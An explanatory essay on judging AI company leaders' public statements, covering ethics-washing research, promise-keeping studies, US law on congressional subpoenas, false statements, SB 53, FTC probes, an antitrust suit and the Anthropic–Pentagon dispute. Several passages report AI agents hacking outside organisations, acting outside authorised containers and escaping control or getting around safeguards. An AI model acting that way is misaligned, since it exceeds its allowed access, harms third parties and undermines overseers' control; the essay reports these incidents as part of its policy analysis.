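Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for a mismatch in a much larger body of text in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications that the company wrote or co-wrote. They counted terms related to ethics, safety and similar ideas by year, used software to group related phrases, and read the documents that mentioned ethics.

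Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8 percent, used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. One of the articles that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. By contrast, the researchers counted 687 uses of "safe" and related words in 2024 alone. Only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. A larger share of the research publications, 17.2 percent, used it, and two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

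The researchers conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting real limits. Their counts can't show this, because they measured only what OpenAI wrote and left comparing it with how the company tested its models or treated its workers to future research. The result also fits the conclusion poorly, since a company that wanted to look ethical would presumably use the word "ethics" more. An article can also be about ethics without using the word, such as one about protecting children from abuse.

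Word counts can mislead in other ways. The study found that OpenAI's uses of "policy" jumped to 143 in 2017, but the word then mostly meant the rule by which a machine-learning program chooses its next action. The totals also don't adjust for how much OpenAI published each year. The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, but the researchers' own reading implies at least 21 uses, so the two methods can't have counted the same thing.

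OpenAI talked about ethics over four times as often in papers for researchers as in articles for the general public. Speakers normally adapt to their audience, so this is no sign of dishonesty. But someone who wants to know what a company thinks should look at what it tells specialists and officials as well as what its chief executive says on a podcast.

### Is a hypocrite wrong?

Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 the watchdog group Public Citizen accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after blocking rules that might prevent them. The charge is fair only against a company that did both. Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped pay for a super PAC network that opposes state AI laws, while Anthropic supported several of those laws.

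Critics could make a narrower version of the charge against Anthropic. If Senators Warren and Blumenthal are right, its executives helped defeat the plan for compulsory government testing. On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed a voluntary scheme instead, Amodei called for compulsory testing. But the earlier plan could have delayed a model's full release by more than four months, and a company could object to that while supporting quicker tests. The records the senators requested would show whether Anthropic objected to compulsory testing itself or only to the delay.

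Even if Public Citizen is right about every company, the warning about cyberattacks could still be true. A doctor who smokes is a hypocrite when she tells her patients to stop, but smoking still causes cancer, and a patient who smoked because she does would be making a mistake.

An executive's conduct is evidence of whether he believes what he says, and it matters more when people have to take his word. Patients can check a doctor's advice against a century of research, but if she recommends a new drug and won't give it to her own children, they have reason to wonder whether she believes in it. Likewise, an executive who says his next model could be catastrophic but keeps to his release date may not believe the warning. Or he may believe it and think that a rival would release something worse, so people have to know what he expects his rivals to do before they can interpret his conduct.

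Inconsistency damages a leader's promises most, because his past behaviour is the best evidence of whether he will keep them. Altman's change of view on licensing gives a senator reason not to drop a licensing bill in return for his assurance that OpenAI will voluntarily submit to outside testing, though it gives her no reason to reject an argument for or against licences.

### Counting the promises that companies keep

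Nearly all of these cases became well known because somebody noticed a mismatch. Reporters seldom write about an executive who did what he said he would. For example, Amodei writes in his second essay on pacing that the outside evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit were at work by November, but this attracted much less attention than the leaked bill. Companies also choose their examples. In the same essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and concludes that its record supports its strategy.

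A list of broken promises can make the less reliable company look better. If one company makes 100 promises and breaks ten, while another makes five and breaks three, a critic who counts only failures will rank the first company as worse, although it kept 90 percent of its promises and the second kept only 40 percent. A fair comparison has to start with a list of promises that somebody compiled before knowing how they would turn out.

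*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, came close to testing whether leaders' public statements match what their companies do. It scored 16 companies, using the same criteria for each, on the eight commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero, on their promise to protect model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

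This study is much better evidence than a collection of embarrassing quotations, and OpenAI's first place would surprise anyone who had read only about its reversals. But the researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing how would have scored zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. The study also covers only one set of company promises, so it doesn't show whether Altman or Musk personally keeps his promises.

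Tracking whether leaders keep their promises also affects what they are willing to promise. An executive who gives no dates or conditions can never clearly break a promise. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, so he would have few reversals to record, but outsiders know far less about his company's plans than about Anthropic's.

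## When may a government act on what a leader says?

Unlike voters, government officials can respond to an executive's statements by questioning him under oath, suing his company or canceling its contracts. American law gives officials wide freedom to ask questions, some power to punish falsehoods, and very little power to punish opinions. In several disputes in 2026, people disagreed about which of these three things an official was doing.

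### What Congress can make someone answer

Congressional committees can order people to testify and hand over documents, and a person who refuses can go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court set limits on this power in *Watkins v. United States* (1957). John Watkins, a trade union organiser, had told a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past cooperation with the Communist Party. He refused to name people who he believed had since left the party, and a court convicted him of contempt of Congress.

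The Supreme Court overturned Watkins's conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure" and that an inquiry must further some legitimate task of Congress. But the court decided the case on a narrower point. The subcommittee had never made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins couldn't tell whether its questions were relevant.

Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the court upheld a former college teacher's conviction for refusing to tell the same committee whether he was a Communist. This time the subject of the inquiry was clear, and the majority declined to examine the committee's motives. A committee with a proper subject can therefore ask hostile questions, even if some of its members mainly want to embarrass the witness.

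Three House committees subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court restated the rule that a congressional subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose and can't be used to enforce the criminal law. It added stricter tests for a president's papers because such a dispute sets one branch of government against another. A subpoena for the papers of an AI company's chief executive would have to meet only the ordinary rules.

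Under those rules, a committee working on a testing law could make Dario Amodei explain how Anthropic tests its models and why he thinks AI might go badly wrong. It would have much more trouble justifying a demand for the names of his friends in effective altruism. In *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963), the Supreme Court sided with the head of a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, who had refused to bring the branch's membership list to a hearing. The Court ruled for him because the state committee, which was investigating communism, hadn't shown a substantial connection between communism and the branch.

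These protections are hard to use. Courts usually won't block a congressional subpoena in advance, so a witness who wants to challenge one has to refuse to comply and risk prosecution. An executive who wants Congress to pass a law, or to leave his company alone, would probably rather answer.

### Senator Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno's letter of 5 October 2026 had no such force. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes its main complaints. Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He quoted Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei himself, who had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Moreno concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc" on public discussion.

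李 reports that Senator Moreno urged Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against the threats he describes. Moreno added that dealing with the risks of frontier AI doesn't require a pause or the surrender of America's technological lead.

One senator can't issue a subpoena on his own, so Amodei could have ignored the letter and repeated his warnings. *Watkins* and *Mazars* limit what Congress can compel, so they don't restrict a letter like this. A committee could probably subpoena Amodei to explain his 25 percent estimate, since Congress was considering laws about the danger. But it couldn't use the subpoena to make him sound more hopeful in public, because a subpoena can only compel evidence.

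Moreno's letter was lawful, but only part of it was legitimate, in the sense that both sides could accept the reasons for it. People can agree that investors should know what Amodei thinks of his own product, whether or not they share his fears. But only people who already think he is wrong have a reason to want him to sound less worried.

Securities law gives a fairly simple answer to Moreno's question about investors. A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about the main risks. If Amodei believes that AI has a one in four chance of going very badly, investors are better off knowing. A chief executive who replaced his warnings with reassurance just before a share sale could also give investors grounds to sue. It would have been fair to ask whether Anthropic's prospectus described the risks as bluntly as Amodei did in interviews.

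Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amodei on 27 October was closer to that question. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models, how the share sale would affect the risks, and how much revenue growth came from customers with no investment ties to the company. She wanted answers by 3 November, before the listing. Moreno and Warren both used the listing to press Amodei, but Warren asked for facts that could help investors regardless of their views on AI.

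Polite requests for facts often fail. On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent Amodei questions about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other companies. Anthropic answered two weeks later. In September, the office complained that the company had withheld the logs and hadn't fully answered most of the questions, including one about how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Greg Casar couldn't force an answer because his party, the Democrats, was in the minority in both houses.

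Officials can also make requests that resemble regulations. On the same day as Warren's letter, three senior House Democrats asked five AI companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or got around safeguards. They also asked for notice of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. The companies could refuse unless a law or a valid agency rule required them to comply. Sen. Sanders's office (2026) had gone further in August with a letter urging Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to keep earlier promises to halt development. Sanders based this demand about conduct on the leaders' own words.

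### When a false statement is unlawful

Lying isn't a crime in itself. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against false claims to military medals, in a case about a California water board member who had falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor. Governments can more easily punish lies that cause a recognised kind of harm, such as cheating a buyer or obstructing an official inquiry. Four laws matter most for AI lab leaders, and all four apply only to material statements, roughly those important enough to affect a decision.

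| Law | Statements covered | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Federal false-statements law | Statements to federal agencies, and in congressional committees' investigations, sworn or unsworn | The speaker must know the statement is false |
| Rule 10b-5, on securities fraud | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | The speaker must know it is misleading or be reckless about that |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that businesses make to consumers | None required for a deceptive claim |
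| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk | Good faith is a defence, if the statement was also reasonable |

The first law would cover an executive who told a committee that his model had passed a test it had failed. It would probably not cover a lie in reply to Moreno, because he wrote on his own behalf and not for a committee's investigation. Witnesses who lie under oath can also commit perjury, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a misleading but literally true answer isn't perjury, because the questioner can ask again. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was asked in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. Senators who question AI executives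 therefore need to know enough to notice when an answer doesn't address the question.

In August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for fraud. He and Tesla settled for $20 million each, without admitting the charge, and he gave up the chairmanship. In 2023 a jury rejected investors' claim for damages, even though the judge had already found the statement untrue. To win, investors have to prove that a statement was false, that it mattered and that it caused their losses.

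A 1995 law gives forecasts more protection. Investors generally can't win damages over a listed company's forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law's protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it didn't apply to any forecasts Anthropic made in connection with its November 2026 offering. Even without that protection, a forecast isn't fraudulent merely because it turns out wrong. Investors couldn't sue Google over Demis Hassabis's remark that artificial general intelligence is close at hand just because it fails to arrive soon.

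In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that even a statement of opinion, such as one beginning "we believe", may be unlawful if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. For example, "We believe our new model is safe" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the model. But courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that nobody relies on it, so a company takes little legal risk when it makes a claim that is hard to check, such as that it is the world's most responsible AI developer.

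Consumer law applies to selling, but an executive's essay may be meant to sell a product, to make a political argument, or both. After Nike used press releases and letters to deny that its suppliers mistreated workers, a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued the company for misleading customers. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, which governments can regulate more strictly than political speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. An AI company that defends its safety record during a political argument could face the same uncertainty.

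### California's rule on catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a claim but ignored his own company's test results therefore isn't protected.

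The wording covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. A company could break the law by falsely claiming to have a dangerous capability to impress investors, just as it could by hiding a real one. But an estimate like Amodei's 25 percent would be very hard to prove false, and he could point to other well-informed people who give similar figures. Prosecuting him for it would also invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, since the law isn't limited to advertising. The ban works much better against factual statements, such as whether a company ran a test and what the results were.

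Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at close to $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. By those figures, the company takes in $1 million every 11 minutes. A public finding that it had lied about a catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

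An early complaint under the law concerned a company's conduct. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to such models if they could also act autonomously for long periods. A law against misleading statements can therefore reward vague wording, as can keeping a record of broken promises.

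European penalties can be far larger. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) mentions a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, but if it does, a developer that gives misleading answers to a formal request could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with the revenue Moreno's figures imply, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Like the American false-statements law, this penalty applies to misleading an official inquiry, not to holding a view about AI.

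### What the FTC is investigating

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is about possible harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

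On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation who said each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it planned to make senior executives testify about their products. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and their consumer-protection purpose, but not the other details.

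Nothing in these accounts suggests that the FTC is investigating the leaders' philosophies or their calls for regulation. Their public statements could still be relevant, since the agency has to know what a company promised before it can decide whether the company misled customers. When the FTC investigated OpenAI in 2023, it asked for all the company's public statements about what its products could do and everything the company had told people about the products' risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*.

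On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They will have to prove that OpenAI made particular claims and that those claims were misleading, neither of which depends on Altman's wealth.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

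A private lawsuit relies much more directly on what the leaders said. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

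Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, warns that even a well-meaning safety alliance between AI companies could violate it. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour isn't enough to show an agreement, because rivals often reach the same decision separately. If four executives say on the same day that the industry should slow down, they may have made a deal or just share an opinion.

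Altman's reply to Amodei is probably the public post most useful to the subscribers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, which could mean joint work or work at his own company. Hassabis's agreement is weaker evidence about Google, because he no longer ran Google DeepMind. The statements OpenAI's representatives made to reporters about its talks with Anthropic and Google may matter more than any of the public posts.

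The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. That is sensible, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that rivals may campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Amodei's essay includes requests to governments and proposals to competitors, and only the proposals to competitors can support the suit.

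Competition officials have acted on an executive's public remarks before. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call how the company would raise its prices if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to fix prices, rather than an opinion about the market, because the rival could take it as an offer. Valassis settled in 2006. A court would have to decide whether Amodei's rivals could take his essay as an offer too, and whether they accepted it.

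### Punishing an opinion

Retaliation is government punishment of a person or company for protected speech. A company that sues over it generally has to show three things:

- the First Amendment protected what it said;
- the government did something that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a substantial reason for what the government did.

The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway, a rule from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Most cases therefore depend on motive. Officials seldom admit they are punishing someone for an opinion, so courts look at timing, what the officials said, and how they treated others in the same position.

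Companies that sell to the government have this protection too. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners in print. They ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment limits a government's power to drop a contractor for speaking out. Courts must still weigh the government's interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak.

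Officials can't get around the First Amendment by pressuring somebody else to punish a speaker. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Some of the insurance policies were illegal, but she couldn't use her power over them to punish the NRA for its views. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages, so a speaker may get no money even if an official violated the First Amendment.

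*Vullo* also lets officials criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, as long as they don't threaten to use their power. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether listeners took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. Moreno's language was harsh, but he had no power of his own to punish Anthropic, and his reported complaints included no threat. The same letter from the FTC chairman, with a reminder about the agency's investigation, would be much more serious.

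An investigation can itself be retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on extremist posts beside advertisements on Musk's X. She found that the agency had probably acted because of that reporting. The 2026 investigation of AI companies differs because it began before the leaders' warnings in September, and the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, so the agency has good reason to limit its questions to products and incidents.

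### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious retaliation dispute began over a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in late February 2026 it gave the company a short deadline. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, called the public quarrel "sophomoric" in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the administration was trying to break a contract it had signed.

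Amodei said officials had threatened to cancel Anthropic's work, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*, he called the last two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He had a point, though a government can depend on a supplier and also worry about that dependence.

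On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority when he announced this on social media. The Pentagon then designated the company under two separate laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that different courts review the two designations, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

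| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or interference it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Spring 2026 | Judge Rita Lin blocked it on 26 March | Three judges refused to block it on 8 April |
| Later ruling | In August, the court found unconstitutional retaliation | On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one |

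Anthropic argued in a San Francisco court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports that the company warned the same could happen to any federal contractor whose views officials disliked. In August, the court agreed that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the supply chain risk designation as based on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude.

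The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic. In April its judges refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to decide the case quickly (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The Pentagon reviewed that designation and confirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). In September the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

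The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the laws are worded differently and an American company fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary". But Anthropic remains excluded under the second law, even though a court has found that the government retaliated against it under the first. That partial victory may not do much to reassure an executive who is deciding whether to criticise the Pentagon.

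Whether the government retaliated against Anthropic depends largely on how it used the company's statements. If a supplier says it won't let its product guide autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can believe it and buy from someone else. The statement is evidence of what the supplier will do, and the military has a strong interest in knowing whether its software will work in a war. Citizens use leaders' beliefs in the same way to predict a company's decisions. The government is retaliating when it imposes a penalty that this prediction can't justify, such as telling agencies with no weapons to stop using Claude for office work.

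The security argument also has a weakness, because every company that trains and updates an AI model can influence it, not just Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that only Anthropic had threatened to get in the way. But Altman said OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the two companies' limits were the same, Anthropic's public defiance would explain its treatment better than security concerns would. However, OpenAI had accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon may have considered that the important difference.

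Congress can investigate this without taking Anthropic's side. In March, Sen. Mark Warner's office announced that he and five other senators had asked six AI companies about the rules under which the Pentagon can use their models (*Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). Comparing the answers would help show whether the Pentagon had rejected terms from Anthropic that it accepted from other companies.

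## How can a statement be weighed fairly, whoever makes it?

Just as the senators put the same questions to six AI companies, listeners can ask the same questions about every speaker, including the ones they agree with. Six steps are enough for most public statements:

1. Identify the kind of statement. Arguments, testimony, forecasts, promises and statements of aims need different evidence, and one essay may contain all of them. The verdict changes if the speaker meant something else, for example if an apparent forecast only described what might happen.
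2. Ask what anyone could check without trusting the speaker. If public data or plain reasoning can settle the matter, use them. The verdict changes when new data appear, or when somebody finds a mistake in the reasoning.
3. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe him. Votes, donations and reputation count as well as money. A gain makes his unsupported word less valuable, but takes nothing away from his evidence. The verdict changes if he gives up the gain, or if the statement turns out to cost him more than it earns.
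4. Look for independent evidence, from people who would probably have noticed if the claim were false and who don't depend on the speaker. The verdict changes if these people all relied on the same report or the same funder.
5. Ask whether the speaker can act on the belief without consent from others. A mistaken belief is more dangerous in someone who can release a model tomorrow than in someone who would first have to persuade Congress. The verdict changes when he gains or loses control, or when a law makes him ask permission.
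6. Choose the mildest form of scrutiny that answers the concern. Public criticism comes first, then required disclosure, official questioning and legal penalty. The verdict changes if he refuses a reasonable request, or if evidence appears that he knowingly lied.

The speaker's motive comes third because people who start with it often stop there. If public data settle the question at the second step, his motive hardly matters. The last two steps help people decide how much to do about the statement, not whether it is true. A powerful executive's statement may deserve a Senate hearing even if it is true, and a stranger's false claim online may deserve no response.

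### Amodei's forecast about office jobs

In an interview published on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases the forecast and doesn't define an entry-level job. Counted from publication, the forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

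The word "could" makes the forecast hard to test. A calm job market in 2030 would hardly count against Amodei if he thought the chance was 10 percent, but he would have been badly wrong if he thought it was 80 percent. He gave no probability, so a critic who calls the forecast false and a supporter who calls it prudent may be talking about different claims.

Anyone can follow the unemployment part through government statistics. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026. The job market was weaker than that rate suggests. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and that the rate fell only because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million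 in a year. But even if AI had driven out that whole million and the statistics had counted them all as unemployed, the rate would have been only about 4.6 percent. Reaching 10 percent by May 2030 would take roughly ten million more unemployed people.

The evidence on young workers is more favourable to Amodei. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks itself instead of helping people do them.

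If entry-level jobs had fallen steadily towards half over five years, about 19 percent would have been gone by November 2026. The 16 percent decline is close to that, but most of it probably came before Amodei spoke, and it covers a narrower group. He also may not have expected a steady fall, since Axios described employers switching to AI "almost overnight".

A later study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no sign of a crisis among graduates. It used a government survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, but this broader rate hadn't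 risen significantly either.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead isn't on a software company's payroll, but she isn't unemployed either. New graduates do have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reports that economists aren't sure AI is the reason.

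Amodei stood to gain from the forecast, because telling employers that AI can replace office staff can also help sell it to them. Axios noted that he had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting his models' abilities. He also suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 percent of their revenue from each use of a model, which he said was "not in my economic interest". That is only weak evidence of sincerity, since Congress wasn't about to pass such a tax. Listeners can check the forecast against job figures without deciding whether he was sincere.

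Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagreed with the forecast's timing. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his July finding that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He found that workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate were doing no worse than others, though hiring of young people in those jobs had softened. McCrory isn't independent of Anthropic, and reassurance about jobs could help the company too. But an employee has little reason to contradict his chief executive in public, and other economists can repeat his comparison because it uses government data.

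Amodei's position has also changed. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, sitting beside the head of JPMorgan Chase, he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the other 10 percent and become far more productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, offers two possible reasons for the softer tone in May, new evidence or the political risk of sounding alarming. Neither explains very well why he sounded alarmed again a month later.

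At the end of 2026, unemployment was far below the range Amodei forecast. Entry-level jobs do seem to have declined for some young workers, as he predicted, but the evidence doesn't show losses close to half. Neither part of his forecast can be proved wrong until May 2030. It would look much more accurate if unemployment rose two or three percentage points, mostly in jobs exposed to AI, and less accurate if hiring of young people recovered.

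Public criticism of Amodei's forecast is enough, because he controls what Anthropic sells but not whether millions of employers dismiss people. A subpoena would add nothing to the data the government already publishes every month. Journalists should ask him how likely he now thinks the outcome is, and what figures by what date would make him withdraw the forecast.

### The essay of 30 November 2026

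Amodei published his second essay on pacing the frontier eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares. In it he calls for federal regulation, but he also makes several other kinds of statement. The table draws on Amodei's text, Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026).

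| What Amodei wrote | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One company that ignores voluntary safety rules can endanger everyone, so the rules must be compulsory | Argument | Look for missing steps |
| Rivals copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit people | Argument that relies on testimony | Ask the recruits and the rivals |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, and no safety incident caused the delay | Testimony | Ask the outside evaluators, or see the records |
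| Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones | Testimony about a new practice | Ask the evaluators whether staff follow it |
| The law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal | Estimate its effects on safety and competition |
| The government should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Proposal | Ask who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal |

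The argument for compulsory rules doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." His critic Dave Karpf takes a similar view. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. Readers who distrust Amodei therefore have an extra reason to accept this part of his essay.

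The argument still has a gap. If one careless company can endanger the public, an American law won't remove the danger, because that company might be Chinese. Amodei's answer is to keep advanced chips from China, block its remote access to data centres, protect model weights, and stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. Experts on export controls can judge better than he can whether those measures would work, and their evidence could strengthen or weaken his case for domestic rules.

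For now, readers have only Amodei's word for why Anthropic delayed training. If Anthropic really gave up two months, it gave rivals time to catch up, but the sacrifice may have been small. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) quotes an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush who expected no material effect on revenue unless the delays grew longer. Anthropic's outside evaluators could help readers check Amodei's account by saying publicly when training had been due to start and whether an incident came before the delay.

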